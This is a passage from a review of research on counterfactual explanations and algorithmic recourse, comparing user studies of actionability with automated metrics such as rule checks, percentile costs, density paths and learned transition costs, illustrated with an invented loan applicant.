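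Almost all of the ratings also correlate with each other. Participants gave all eight ratings of a scenario together, and someone who dislikes a scenario may mark it down on everything. Domnich and colleagues ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few dimensions behind many ratings. One dimension accounted for 40.5% of the variation and was closely related to feasibility, trust, consistency, fairness and completeness. They take this as a sign that people form a general impression of a counterfactual as good or bad.

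When ratings overlap this much, each coefficient depends on which other ratings are in the model. If feasibility and trust are left out, the coefficient for consistency is almost five times as large, and the one for fairness is more than ten times as large. Understandability has a negative coefficient in both models, even though people who found a scenario easier to understand tended to be more satisfied with it. This doesn't mean that developers should write less clearly, and it is risky for the same reason to read the coefficient for feasibility as the effect of making a counterfactual more feasible.

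A general impression can't be the whole explanation, though. Consistency and feasibility load about equally on the common dimension (0.77 and 0.78), but consistency's coefficient in the full model is less than a fifth of feasibility's. So satisfaction has some specific connection to feasibility and trust. People may really care about being able to act, or they may just have read the satisfaction statement carefully.

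Domnich and colleagues removed feasibility and trust at the same time, so the drop from 75.7% to 58.0% does not show how much feasibility contributes alone. The small coefficient for fairness is also misleading. Advice to change one's gender or age is both unfair and impractical, so the feasibility rating may already reflect some of the objection to its unfairness. Every scenario with a low fairness rating also had low satisfaction. The regression also treats the 5,880 sets of ratings as independent, although each person supplied 30 of them, so the true standard errors are probably larger than the reported values of about 0.01.

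### Changing the advice

To find out whether actionability causes better reactions, researchers have to vary the explanation itself. Kirfel and Liefgreen (2021) varied whether the features were actionable, and they state their conclusion in the paper's title: actionability "shapes people's perceptions" of counterfactual explanations. In *Leveraging Actionable Explanations to Improve People's Reactions to AI-based Decisions* (2024), Langer and Valera varied whether a rejection letter contained advice and which feature the advice was about.

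They asked 138 people to imagine that they wanted to buy a house and had applied for a loan at five banks, where AI systems had rejected them. Participants read the five rejection letters in random order. One letter gave no reason, one cited an insufficient bank balance, and one cited an insufficient monthly income. The other two instead gave advice on how to raise the chance of approval, one by having a 10% higher monthly income and the other by requesting a 10% smaller loan.

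After each letter, participants rated its actionability, the attractiveness of the bank and the fairness of the decision. They also rated informational justice, which is how good the explanation was, and procedural justice, which includes whether the procedure was free of bias. All scales ran from 1 to 5. The table shows the differences in average ratings.

| Rating | Any explanation compared with none | Advice compared with a reason only | Advice on the loan compared with advice on income |
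|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived actionability | +1.71 | +0.63 | +0.39 |
| Attractiveness of the bank | +0.87 | +0.38 | −0.20 |
| Fairness | +1.05 | +0.32 | +0.16 (not significant) |
| Informational justice | +1.42 | +0.42 | +0.06 (not significant) |
| Procedural justice | +0.71 | +0.10 | 0.00 (not significant) |

Any explanation was much better than none, and advice was better than a bare reason. This is good evidence that banks should tell people something, but weaker evidence that people value actionability. As Langer and Valera point out, a letter with advice gives more information about how the system works, so people may have liked it because they understood more. The advice also implies that the applicant still has a chance, which a bare reason does not.

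The comparison between the two pieces of advice is more informative, because both letters have the same form and about the same amount of detail. Langer and Valera expected people to find it easier to ask for less money than to earn more, and to prefer the bank that suggested it. People did find it easier, but the advice to ask for less money made the bank less attractive and did not clearly improve any other ratings.

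They suggest in hindsight that participants imagined needing the full amount, and that a bank that tells people to borrow less does not sound like a good place to borrow. The made-up applicant who needs $15,000 for a van would probably react the same way to the smaller loan in counterfactual C.

The experiment has some flaws. Every letter listed the data the bank had used (age, tenure, income and bank balance), so advice about the loan amount may have seemed unrelated to the decision. A 10% smaller loan and a 10% higher income are also not equally large changes in any meaningful sense. One of the letters that gave only a reason should have named the loan amount but named the bank balance by mistake. Since everyone read all five letters, the contrast may have made the differences larger than they would be for someone who gets only one.

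Even so, the results show that correlations between ratings can be misleading. Participants who gave higher actionability ratings across the five letters also found the banks more attractive, with a correlation of 0.61, but attractiveness fell when Langer and Valera made the advice more actionable. Someone who had seen only the correlation would probably have predicted a rise. The regression on the CounterEval ratings is also correlational, so it could mislead in the same way.

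### Clearer advice and more useful advice

People may also value an explanation because it makes clear what they would have to do, whether or not they could do it. *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) compared counterfactuals that give a single value for each feature with ones that give a range. The made-up lender could tell the applicant that it would approve an income of $45,000, or that it would approve any income from $45,000 to $70,000 combined with any loan from $10,000 to $15,000. With a complicated model, an applicant who knows only the single value can't be sure that $46,000 would also be enough.

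VanNostrand and colleagues randomly assigned 252 people to see one of these two types, presented as a table, text or a graphic. The participants then answered 12 questions about mock loan decisions, such as which change would most likely get an application approved, and earned a bonus for correct answers.

| Measure | Single values | Ranges | Partial η² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (out of 12) | 5.46 | 9.24 | 0.47 |
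| How well people thought they understood (0 to 25) | 13.49 | 18.33 | 0.20 |
| Confidence in their predictions (0 to 4) | 1.31 | 2.17 | 0.15 |

Partial η² is the share of the variation that the type of explanation accounts for once the other factors in the experiment are set aside. Ranges also increased satisfaction with the explanations (partial η² = 0.16) and, to a smaller extent, trust in the algorithm's decisions (0.06). Presenting the explanations as graphics rather than text made no clear difference to understanding, although people who saw graphics finished about two minutes faster.

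The open answers help explain why single values did so badly. Of the 125 people who saw single values, 45 said they had judged applications by their closeness to the counterfactual, but an application can be close to an approved one and still be refused.

The experiment shows that people like explanations that let them work out what will happen. It does not show that they like explanations with feasible changes, because VanNostrand and colleagues did not vary whether people could make the changes and did not ask. In fact, they told participants not to rely on their own assumptions, and they included some counterintuitive changes on purpose. Domnich and colleagues cite the study as evidence that people's satisfaction depends on their perceived ability to act, but the experiment manipulated only what people knew. (A range might also seem more feasible, since it is easier to hit than an exact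 value, so the two can't be separated completely.)

Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, come closer to varying feasibility, in a setting where people control many of the inputs. They wrote software that explains why devices in a smart home or office did something unexpected. They showed six scenes to 17 people they knew through personal contacts, and asked them to rank a causal explanation, a counterfactual and no explanation for each scene. In one scene, the air conditioning was on because it was sunny and all the windows were closed. According to the counterfactual, it would have been off if the door had been open for more than ten minutes and at least one window had been open.

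Participants did not consistently prefer either causal or counterfactual explanations. They preferred causal explanations under time pressure and found their language much clearer (an average rating of 4.24, compared with 2.94 for counterfactuals), but rated the content of counterfactuals slightly higher (3.65 compared with 3.53). People who had said beforehand that they wanted solutions more than reasons tended to choose counterfactuals.

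Trapp and colleagues also report that the preference for counterfactuals was "significantly stronger" when people could act on them, but they give no test statistics. It is also unclear which scenes they counted as actionable. In the text, they say Scene 2 had an actionable counterfactual and Scene 5 allowed no change. In their table, however, Scene 2 is about a meeting room that is locked because it is before 8:30 in the morning, which nobody can change, and Scene 5 is about the air conditioning. The scenes seem to be swapped in either the text or the table. They also differed in urgency and setting, and with only six scenes it is hard to separate the effects of these differences from that of actionability.

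Two of the counterfactuals show that control over a feature isn't enough to make advice useful. In one, a speaker in the social room would have been off if there had been a meeting in a meeting room. In the other, the lights would have been brighter if someone had connected a device to the projector. People could do either, but it would be odd to call a meeting to turn off the music. The causal explanation of the air conditioning, by contrast, suggests opening a window without explicitly recommending it.

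### Reasonable advice

How people feel about the decision also affects how actionable they find the advice. *AIの判定に対する初期の受容態度がアルゴリズミック・リコースにおけるユーザ認識に及ぼす影響* (roughly, "How initial acceptance of AI decisions affects users' perceptions of algorithmic recourse"; Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima, 2026) reports an experiment with 534 people about a car loan application. Participants who did not accept the AI's decision at the start found the later recommendation less reasonable and less actionable, and ended up with a more negative attitude to the decision. A low actionability rating may therefore partly express annoyance at the refusal. Researchers who compare two methods on different groups of people should check that the groups were equally annoyed at the start.

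Tominaga and colleagues found that some participants changed their minds and accepted the decision when they saw the recommendation as an explanation of the lender's criteria or as a realistic plan. This finding gives some support both to the view that counterfactuals should help people understand decisions and to the view that they should help people act.

The same three researchers also published a conference paper on initial acceptance in 2025. As Budde and colleagues summarise it, perceived reasonableness correlated strongly with whether people finally accepted the decision. Perceived actionability went with greater acceptance only when it was low. In other words, people seem to care whether they can carry out a recommendation at all, but once they think they can, it may not matter much to them whether it is fairly easy or very easy. (Distance seems to matter even less. In *Reassessing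 Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, a study with 362 participants, it did not correlate with people's acceptance of recommendations.)

The strong result for reasonableness has a similar weakness to the satisfaction statement. Someone who thinks it is reasonable for a lender to ask for $5,000 more income has nearly accepted that the lender was right to refuse. The two ratings may be correlated because they measure almost the same opinion.

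Acceptance is also a questionable goal. A lender benefits when rejected applicants accept its decisions, but an applicant it treated unfairly would be better off contesting the decision. If a reasonable-sounding recommendation persuades her to accept the decision, an evaluation based on acceptance will count the recommendation as a success.

People may value being consulted as well as getting suitable advice. Budde and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Uth and others in which people were more satisfied when they could state their preferences, but did not consistently react better to recommendations that followed them. They also cite earlier work in which having a say was enough to make people see a decision as fairer. A system that asks applicants what they can change might therefore get better ratings even if it ignored their answers, so a study of personalised advice needs a comparison group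 whose members also state their preferences.

Another experiment by the same researchers supports giving applicants a few different options rather than a long list. NTT (2026), the Japanese telecommunications company where two of the three researchers work, summarises the experiment, in which 750 people saw sets of recommendations that varied in size and diversity. In small sets, more diverse recommendations made people more willing to act without adding psychological burden. In large sets, diversity made the mental effort more noticeable.

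### Why the results differ

The clearest conflict is between CounterEval, where feasibility is one of the two best predictors of satisfaction, and the experiment by Langer and Valera, where more actionable advice brought no clear benefit. The studies measured different outcomes, and there is no reason to expect actionability to have an equal effect on satisfaction with an explanation, perceived fairness, acceptance of a decision and liking for an organisation. For example, a participant can think that a letter explains very well how to get a loan and still not want to borrow from that bank.

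The studies also covered different ranges of actionability. CounterEval included advice that nobody could follow, such as changing one's age. In Langer and Valera's experiment, even the letter about income was rated about 3.55 out of 5 for actionability on average. If people mainly object to impossible advice, as the 2025 conference paper suggests, we would expect a large effect in CounterEval and a small one between the two letters.

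But the CounterEval ratings give little support to this idea. If satisfaction rose steeply at low feasibility and then levelled off, a model that can fit curves should have predicted it better than a straight line. Domnich and colleagues tried one such model, a random forest, and it explained 73.8% of the variation in ratings left out of training, compared with 73.7% for linear regression. The levelling-off may apply to acceptance but not to satisfaction, or it may be weaker than the summary by Budde and colleagues suggests.

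Differences in role may explain another mismatch. Langer and Valera describe an earlier study in which participants played loan officers and chose explanations to send to applicants. They preferred more actionable explanations, but found it impolite to tell people to increase their income by changing jobs. In Langer and Valera's own experiment, where participants were the applicants, the letter about income harmed the bank's image less than the letter about the loan. Applicants may worry less about politeness than about affording the house. The wording also differed, since Langer and Valera's income letter did not mention changing jobs.

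Professional background is a less convincing explanation. In CounterEval, people with different rating patterns differed in machine learning experience (p = 0.030) and medical background (p = 0.016). However, Domnich and colleagues tested six background variables, and neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for that many tests.

The wording of the questions probably matters more. Langer and Valera measured perceived actionability by averaging ratings of three statements: that the explanation was actionable, that the participant would now know what to do differently, and that it would be easy to apply successfully in future. Advice to ask for a smaller loan does well on all three, but none of them covers whether the smaller loan would still be enough to buy the house. The advice may have seemed both more actionable and less welcome because the questionnaire did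 not ask whether people would be willing to follow it. Longer questionnaires, such as the seven-question tool by Singh and colleagues, can separate some of these meanings of actionability.

An experiment could test this directly by keeping the letter constant and changing the applicant's circumstances. All participants would read that the lender would approve a loan of $12,500. Half would imagine needing a van that costs $12,000, and the other half one that costs $15,000. Since the letter is the same, any difference in their ratings would have to come from whether the advice suits the person who receives it.

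## How do automated metrics score actionability?

Most researchers who propose a method for generating counterfactuals test it by computing scores on hundreds or thousands of cases from a dataset, without asking people to rate the results. Datasets rarely record what each person could or would change, so actionability scores have to use a substitute. This may be a list of permitted changes, the spread of values in the population, whether there are other people at the stages between the current and proposed states, or how many people made the same change in the past. These substitutes give different results even for the applicant at the made-up lender.

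### Rules about what may change

The most common substitute is a set of rules written by the method's designers. A rule may declare a feature immutable, let it move in only one direction, or limit it to a range. The score is the share of counterfactuals that break none of the rules:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\,x'_i \text{ satisfies every rule for } x_i\,\right]$$

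Here *n* is the number of counterfactuals, and the term in the sum is 1 if counterfactual *x′* passes and 0 if it fails. *Fair Recourse for All* defines the simplest version, in which a counterfactual passes if every feature it changes is on a list of actionable features.

The made-up applicant's four counterfactuals are being two years older (A), having $5,000 more income (B), borrowing $2,500 less (C) and having one more level of education (D). If age is immutable, A fails and the set scores 0.75. If age may rise but not fall, all four pass and the set scores 1.0.

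Both rules are defensible. *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) mentions both, and justifies the stricter one by saying that people can hardly wait many years for a better outcome. Whether the two years in A are too long a wait depends on what the applicant wants the loan for. The choice of rule matters even more if the evaluator scores only the nearest counterfactual, which is A, because the rule then determines whether this applicant contributes 0 or 1.

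When there are several rules, evaluators also have to decide how to combine them. Mahajan, Tan and Sharma (2019), in *Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers*, use a harmonic mean. If a share *s*₁ of the counterfactuals satisfies one constraint and a share *s*₂ satisfies another, the score is

$$\frac{2 s_1 s_2}{s_1 + s_2}$$

The harmonic mean is low if either share is low. With shares of 1.0 and 0.1, it is 0.18, while the ordinary average is 0.55. A method therefore can't make up for constantly breaking one constraint by always satisfying the other. However, the harmonic mean can be higher than the share of counterfactuals that satisfy both constraints. Suppose age is immutable and the loan may not shrink, because the applicant needs the full $15,000. A breaks the first constraint and C breaks the second, so both shares and their harmonic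 mean are 0.75, but only B and D, half the set, satisfy both constraints.

These scores measure actionability in its most common technical sense, which is whether a feature is allowed to change. Range limits add a little information about how far it can change. The scores don't measure effort. B and D both pass, although one requires $5,000 more income and the other perhaps two years of study. The scores also don't measure whether the applicant would be willing to make the change, would know what to do, or would get the loan afterwards.

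The lists of actionable features can be odd. For one criminal justice dataset in *Fair Recourse for All*, the model predicts a score from records of arrests, shootings and similar events. The paper lists two features as actionable, the trend in a person's criminal activity and their age at their latest arrest. A person can raise their age at the latest arrest only by being arrested again. On a dataset about Alzheimer's disease, the actionable features include the patient's score on the MMSE, a short test of memory and thinking, though patients can't choose that score.

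*Fair Recourse for All* justifies these choices by saying that policy or rehabilitation programmes can influence the features in the first case, and that clinical intervention can improve or monitor those in the second. This may be true of some of the features, but someone other than the recipient would have to act. A counterfactual that changes only the MMSE score would still count as a change that "the individual can feasibly" make.

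### Action sets and percentiles

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, turned such rules into a search problem. For each person, the designers write down an action set, which contains all the changes the person is allowed to make from where they are now. Some features can't change, some can change in only one direction (people can gain a PhD but not lose it), and others can change within limits. The search then looks for the cheapest action that reverses the decision:

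$$\min_{a} \; \text{cost}(a; x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x + a) = \text{approved}, \quad a \in A(x)$$

Here *a* is the list of changes and *A(x)* is the action set for a person with features *x*. For linear models, such as the made-up lender's, a computer can solve this problem exactly, either finding the optimal action or proving that no action in the set works.

Suppose the applicant can raise their income by at most $4,000, needs the full $15,000 and can't change their education, and the designers treat age as fixed. The best score they can reach is 99, so they have no recourse. If they could manage with $14,500, the loan would lower their score by one point less, and with the extra $4,000 of income they would reach exactly 100.

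This gives evaluators the share of rejected people who have any recourse, which the share of passing counterfactuals does not measure. An auditor can use it to check the model itself before anyone sends out explanations. But a proof that no action exists covers only the actions the designers listed. If they leave out an action that would change the model's decision, the search will wrongly classify some people as having no recourse.

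To put a cost on an action, Ustun and colleagues compare it with the rest of the population. Let *Q*ⱼ(*v*) be the share of people whose value for feature *j* is *v* or lower. One of their cost functions is the largest shift in percentile among the changed features:

$$\text{cost}(a; x) = \max_{j} \left| Q_j(x_j + a_j) - Q_j(x_j) \right|$$

The following table applies it to A to D, with invented figures for the lender's applicants.

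| Counterfactual | Share at or below the old value | Share at or below the new value | Percentile cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: two years older | 22% | 27% | 0.05 |
| B: $5,000 more income | 50% | 58% | 0.08 |
| C: loan $2,500 smaller | 40% | 34% | 0.06 |
| D: one more level of education | 70% | 100% | 0.30 |

C now has a smaller distance than B, although the applicant's circumstances are the same and B had the smaller distance (0.05 compared with 0.10) when distance was the change divided by the feature's range.

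Percentile shifts can still be equal for changes that are not equally hard. Moving from the 50th to the 55th percentile of income is a shift of 0.05, and so is moving from the 90th to the 95th, which is usually harder. Ustun and colleagues therefore also define a cost function that takes the logarithm of the ratio of the share of people above the old value to the share above the new one. The cost is then ln(0.50/0.45) = 0.11 for the first move and ln(0.10/0.05) = 0.69 for the second.

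Percentile costs give an estimate of effort, which a yes-or-no rule cannot. They measure how many people someone would have to overtake, which is a reasonable guess at difficulty for things that people compete for, such as high incomes. But the guess can be wrong. If another lender's applicants nearly all earned between $40,000 and $45,000, the same raise might have a percentile cost of 0.80 instead of 0.08, although the applicant would have to work the same number of extra hours.

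### Paths through the data

*FACE*, the method by Poyiadzi and colleagues, takes the stages between the two states into account. It treats each person in the data as a point and links points that are close to each other. A link between points *i* and *j* has the length

$$w_{ij} = f\!\left(\hat{p}\!\left(\frac{x_i + x_j}{2}\right)\right) \cdot d(x_i, x_j)$$

where *d* is the distance between the two points, *p̂* is an estimate of how densely the data fill the space halfway between them, and *f* is a function that is larger where the data are sparser, such as the negative logarithm. The method then finds the shortest path from the recipient to someone whom the model approves and who is not an outlier.

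Suppose a direct step covers a distance of 0.10 but crosses a region with density 0.01. Its weighted length is 0.10 × 4.61 = 0.46. A detour takes two steps of 0.06 each through regions with density 0.30, so its weighted length is 2 × 0.06 × 1.20 = 0.14. The method chooses the detour, even though it is longer in ordinary distance, because other people occupy the states along the way.

This can prevent some bad advice. A counterfactual might consist of plausible values but lie across a gap in the data, and the gap may exist because people can't stay in those states for long. However, the data describe different people at one point in time, so their density doesn't show whether anyone has ever moved from one point to the next. If many applicants are aged 30, 31 and 32, a path from 32 back to 30 would look as easy as a path from 30 to 32.

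Madaan and Bedathur (2026) give an example of the problem in *Follow the Herd*, where they ran several methods on simulated loan applicants. One applicant was a 29-year-old female software developer with $83,000 in the bank. FACE's counterfactual for her was a 42-year-old man of a different race with $602,000. The data includes many men and women of each race, so a path from her to this counterfactual can stay in well-populated regions throughout.

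FACE lets designers forbid particular links, and a rule against changing race or sex would have excluded this result. But the advice would then be reasonable because of the rule rather than the density, and the designers would again have to decide which features are immutable. Density alone measures a form of plausibility and is only weak evidence that this person could make the change.

### Costs learned from past changes

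Madaan and Bedathur try to do without such rules by using data that follow the same people over time. If many people in a similar position went on to make a change, they infer that the change is easy. In their formula, the cost of moving from the state *x*₀ to the state *x* is

$$\text{cost}(x \mid x_0) \propto -\log p(x \mid x_0)$$

where *p* is the probability, estimated from past records, that someone in state *x*₀ is in state *x* at the next time step. Their method trains a model to predict people's next states and then steers it towards states that the lender would approve.

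This improves on density in two ways. It can treat a change as harder in one direction than the other, so building up savings can count as harder than spending them. And because people in the records rarely change race, the model can learn that race is fixed without anyone specifying it. For the software developer, the method kept race and sex unchanged. In the counterfactual it produced, she was a year older, with one more year in the same job and $127,000 in the bank, which amounts to advising her to carry on as before and apply again next year.

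To apply the formula to the made-up applicant, suppose the lender has records of 1,000 similar people over one year. The figures are also invented and cover each change separately.

| Counterfactual | People who made the change within a year | Probability | Cost (−ln *p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: $5,000 more income | 200 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| C: loan $2,500 smaller | 120 | 0.12 | 2.12 |
| D: one more level of education | 20 | 0.02 | 3.91 |

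A takes two steps of one year each. Everyone ages a year in each step, so both steps have a probability of 1 and the total cost is 0, even though A would break the rules if age were treated as immutable.

C also shows that rare changes aren't always difficult. Anyone can ask for a smaller loan by writing a different number on the form, but few people do, because they need the money. The low probability reflects what people want as well as what they can do, and it may also reflect what they know. If the lender counts documented overtime but hasn't told anyone, hardly any past applicants will have sent in their payslips, and this easy step will look very difficult. An explanation would be especially useful here because it could tell people about an option they had overlooked.

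A recipient needs to know how likely they are to succeed if they try to make the change. The records show how many people made the change, but not how many tried.

Past changes may also reflect unequal opportunity. Suppose half of the 1,000 people in the records are women, and that 150 men but only 50 women got the raise. The cost of B is then −ln 0.30 = 1.20 for men and −ln 0.10 = 2.30 for women. If men and women are equally likely to ask for a smaller loan, the cost of C is 2.12 for both. A method that picks the lowest-cost option would therefore advise men to earn more and women to borrow less. The difference in cost may accurately describe inequality in the labour market, but the advice would help to preserve that inequality. Leaving gender out of the records would not solve the problem, because B would then have a cost of 1.61 for everyone, which understates how hard the raise has been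 for women to get.

### How well the learned costs performed

On three datasets, Madaan and Bedathur's method did much better than the four methods they compared it with. On the simulated loan data, it found recourse for 49.5% of people at a cost of no more than 2, while the others did so for close to 0%. Its average cost was 1.25, compared with 68.51 for the next best method and 107.0 for FACE.

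The researchers wrote the cost functions behind these results by hand and did not show them to any of the methods. This is better than scoring a method with its own formula, but the function for the loan data is strange. It adds one point for each year of waiting, one for a change of lifestyle and, according to the comments in the code, 100 if age or education goes down. It adds nothing for more savings or a different job, or for a change of race or sex, although the paper says that changes of race or sex should have a high cost.

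The age rule, as printed, also adds the 100 points if age stays the same. Methods that look for the smallest change often leave age alone, as two of them did for the software developer, so they would receive this penalty. The new method predicts the following year, so it avoids the penalty almost automatically. This rule may account for much of the gap in average cost.

Another of their metrics is the likelihood of the recommended state given the current one. The new method also does best on this metric, but that is expected because it was designed to find likely next states.

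Two of the datasets are entirely synthetic, and the third adds simulated changes over time to a real census dataset. For the loan data, the researchers wrote the rules by which people age, study, change jobs and save, and the method then learned those rules from the simulated records. Its costs therefore still come from human assumptions, and the experiments can't show whether real people's histories are a good guide to what others could do. Some of the simulated careers are also implausible. The lender refuses a loan to one student with a balance of −$266,000, then approves her ten years later, when she is an artist with a balance of −$350,000 and almost the same very low credit score.

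The paper's learned cost function also assigns no cost to getting older, while its hand-written one adds cost for every year. The hand-written function is closer to how a rejected applicant would see the wait.

### Scoring a method on its own rules

A method that is not allowed to break a rule will score perfectly on a check of that rule. For the made-up lender, suppose one method never changes age and another can. If the evaluator treats age as immutable, the first scores 1.0 on any dataset and the second may score 0.75. This difference shows only that the designers built the rule into the first method. If the evaluator lets age rise, both methods may score 1.0, and the first method's apparent advantage disappears.

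A perfect score can still be informative when a method's design guarantees it. *Counterfactuals for Feature-Weighted Clustering* (Fawley and Cordeiro de Amorim, 2026) uses k-means, which assigns each case to the group with the nearest centre. A counterfactual here states what would move a case into another group. The paper's method searches only inside the target group's region, so its validity is 100% by design. An earlier method stops at the border between the original group and the target group, and if there are more than two groups, that point may belong to a third. The earlier method's validity was 80.6% over about 26 million comparisons.

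This result is informative because the clustering determines group membership, and both methods were meant to reach the target group. A dataset has no comparable facts about actionability. A perfect actionability score means that the counterfactuals obey the rules, but the rules may be wrong about what people can change.

Papers from 2026 mostly avoid reporting an empty score. They impose the rules while generating counterfactuals and then measure other things.

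| Work | Rules imposed | What the evaluation reports |
|---|---|---|
| *Fair Recourse for All* | Only listed features may change | Success rates by group, validity, plausibility, distance, number of changes |
| *ElliCE* | Immutable features, ranges and directions | Validity, distance, plausibility, robustness to a change of model |
| Fernandes Machado and Huang | Immutable features keep their values | Whether each method can meet the rule |
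| Altmeyer and colleagues | Age fixed in the real tabular data | Distance with age fixed |
| Fawley and Cordeiro de Amorim | Some features fixed, by meaning or at random | Share of cases for which a counterfactual exists |

Fernandes Machado and Huang make this requirement most explicit by treating actionability as an axiom, so a method that fails it is disqualified. The published versions of two of the four methods they use had no way to hold immutable features constant, so they added one. Making actionability an entry requirement is sensible, since a method gets no credit for meeting it.

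When a paper compares several methods without scoring actionability, readers may not see that some methods were free to change more features than others. *Fair Recourse for All* reports that it restricted one of its three comparison methods to the same actionable features, but mentions no such restriction for the other two. Their counterfactuals may be closer to the original cases because they change features that the new method has to leave alone. Reporting the share of each method's counterfactuals that follow the actionability rules would have shown whether this happened.

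The result that Altmeyer and colleagues report as actionability is a distance. They train models on counterfactuals so that the models rely less on protected features, then measure how much people's other features have to change when the protected ones can't. If a lender's model gives less weight to age, for example, the same change in other features can bring a rejected applicant closer to approval. The distance fell by 18% on average over nine datasets. It fell by 66% on one set of credit data and rose by 18% on another.

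These figures show that the training often works as intended, but a shorter distance is only a rough sign that advice is easier to follow. One of the nine datasets consists of handwritten digits, where the protected features are rows of pixels that nobody has to act on. The distances also cover only valid counterfactuals. On one synthetic dataset, the distance fell by 41%, but with the protected feature fixed, 34% of counterfactuals were valid, compared with 56% for ordinary training. If the failed searches were the difficult ones, the average distance would fall without anyone's situation improving. Altmeyer and colleagues reply that longer searches would find more valid counterfactuals.

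The share of cases for which a method finds a counterfactual helps reveal such problems, because a method can't raise it by giving up on difficult cases. Fawley and Cordeiro de Amorim measured how this share changes as they fixed more features at random. With three quarters of the features fixed, their method found a counterfactual in 88.7% of cases on a breast cancer dataset, but in only 24.0% on an iris flower dataset. The iris dataset has four features, so only one could still change, while the cancer dataset has 30.

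This measures how much room the data leave for a search, not what a patient or a flower can do. Fawley and Cordeiro de Amorim write that for datasets in which nobody is going to intervene, such restrictions are not "claims about real-world recourse". Few papers add this warning, although many use similar data.

### The same rules for different people

A single rule about which features can change can't suit every recipient. In an example from the German Credit dataset, *ElliCE* held age fixed and suggested a smaller loan over a shorter period. That would not help an applicant who needs the full amount to buy a van. Fixing the loan size for everyone would suit that applicant, but it would take away the easiest option from people who had asked for more than they needed. Other researchers therefore ask each person what they can change and how hard each change would be.

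Uniform rules and distances can also hide unequal treatment. *Fair Recourse for All* compares how far members of two groups have to move, and takes similar distances as a sign that recourse is about equally feasible for both. On census data, with race as the protected attribute, the average distance in one of its set-ups was 0.033 for each group. People could change their education, working hours and capital gains. An extra year of education counts as the same distance for someone whose parents pay the fees as for someone who supports a family. If such circumstances differ between the groups, one group needs more effort to move the same distance, and the comparison doesn't show it.

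Altmeyer and colleagues see a similar risk in their own method. Education or type of employment may be harder to change for underprivileged groups, and a company could deliberately build a model whose explanations rely on such features. They add that fixing the immutable features may not be enough, because other features can act as proxies for them. At a real lender, years of employment might be strongly correlated with age. A counterfactual that adds ten years of employment would satisfy a rule that fixes age, even though the applicant would have to get ten years older to follow it.

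Designers could add a rule for each pair of linked features. Causal approaches to recourse instead try to model these links directly.

### What the checks are good for

In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications with metrics that score explanations without human participants, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. They defend such metrics as objective, quantitative and a way to save the time and cost of experiments with people. The 196 participants in CounterEval spent about 137 hours in total on 30 scenarios, while a computer can run millions of comparisons like those between the two clustering methods. A developer who changes a method every day can use an automated check to test each version without having to recruit 200 people each time.

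The checks are also repeatable, because the same counterfactual gets the same score under the same rules, whoever runs the check. Dembinsky and colleagues note that people's ratings of an identical explanation vary with the task and the rater's cultural background, and that developers who judge their own explanations are prone to confirmation bias. Automated scores also depend on human judgment, but that judgment is in the rules, which other researchers can examine and dispute only if the paper prints them. For example, a score of 0.75 is hard to interpret without knowing whether the rules allowed age to increase.

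The checks also catch gross failures. A simple rule against changing race or sex would have rejected FACE's advice to the software developer, and a similar rule would reject any advice to become younger. Researchers can reject such advice without a user study, and a method that often produces it isn't ready to be tested with users.

Failing a check is therefore stronger evidence about actionability than passing one. A counterfactual that breaks a rule that holds for everyone is useless as advice, though it may still explain the decision. But participants have described some recommendations as impossible even though these satisfied all of the designers' constraints. Dembinsky and colleagues themselves call evaluation with people the gold standard for judging whether explanations help their users.

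## Do the standard metrics predict what users think?

Proximity and sparsity don't measure whether anyone can follow the advice, but they would still be useful if they predicted it, and many researchers assume they do. The benchmark *RecourseBench* (2026), for example, treats changing fewer features as better because such changes are "cognitively and operationally simpler".

Few studies have tested this assumption by comparing counterfactuals' scores on the metrics with people's judgments of the same counterfactuals. Apart from a 20-person pilot on proximity in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), the main evidence comes from two experiments. In one, participants rated explanations about mushrooms and patients. In the other, participants said whether they would follow advice based on their own profiles.

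### Seven metrics, five questions

Liedeker and colleagues used three public datasets. Their models classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous, assigned people to one of seven obesity levels based on their eating habits and physical condition, and predicted heart disease from clinical measurements. They generated the counterfactuals with a single method, which searches for inputs that are close to the original and resemble typical members of the target class. It found a valid counterfactual for 47% of the test cases. From these they chose 30 about mushrooms, 30 about obesity and all 25 about heart disease.

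Liedeker and colleagues recruited 167 participants through Prolific. Each participant rated 12 explanations, and each explanation received about 24 sets of ratings. Participants saw the original case next to the counterfactual, with the changes highlighted, and answered five questions about whether the model's prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The answers were closely related, so the researchers averaged them into a single quality score. The accuracy question counts for a fifth of that score, although it concerns the prediction and not the explanation.

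They then computed seven metrics for each counterfactual. Four are sparsity, proximity, distance to the nearest training cases, and diversity, which they define as how unrelated the changed features are. The table explains the other three, with invented figures for the made-up lender.

| Metric | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle score | The probabilities that two different models give the target class, multiplied together | One model gives approval a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.8, so the score is 0.72 |
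| Trust score | How much closer the counterfactual is to training cases of its new class than to those of any other class | The nearest approved applicants are 0.10 away on average and the nearest refused ones 0.15, so the score is 1.5 |
| Completeness | How much of the importance of the five most influential features belongs to features the counterfactual changes | The five have importances of 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1, and the counterfactual changes only the first, so the score is 0.4 |

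The trust score does not measure how much people trust the explanation. None of the seven metrics uses information about what people can change.

### The direction of the scale

Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with the quality score (r = 0.307, p = 0.004). It accounted for about 9% of the variation in quality. The correlations of the other six metrics were all between −0.1 and 0.1.

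Some correlations within single datasets were much stronger, but their signs differed between datasets. For mushrooms, sparsity, proximity, diversity and distance to the training data correlated negatively with several ratings (−0.38 to −0.64). For obesity, diversity, the trust score and completeness correlated positively (0.37 to 0.52). For heart disease, no correlation was significant. Pooling the datasets can therefore hide a relationship. For example, diversity's negative correlation with quality for mushrooms and its positive one for obesity largely cancelled out.

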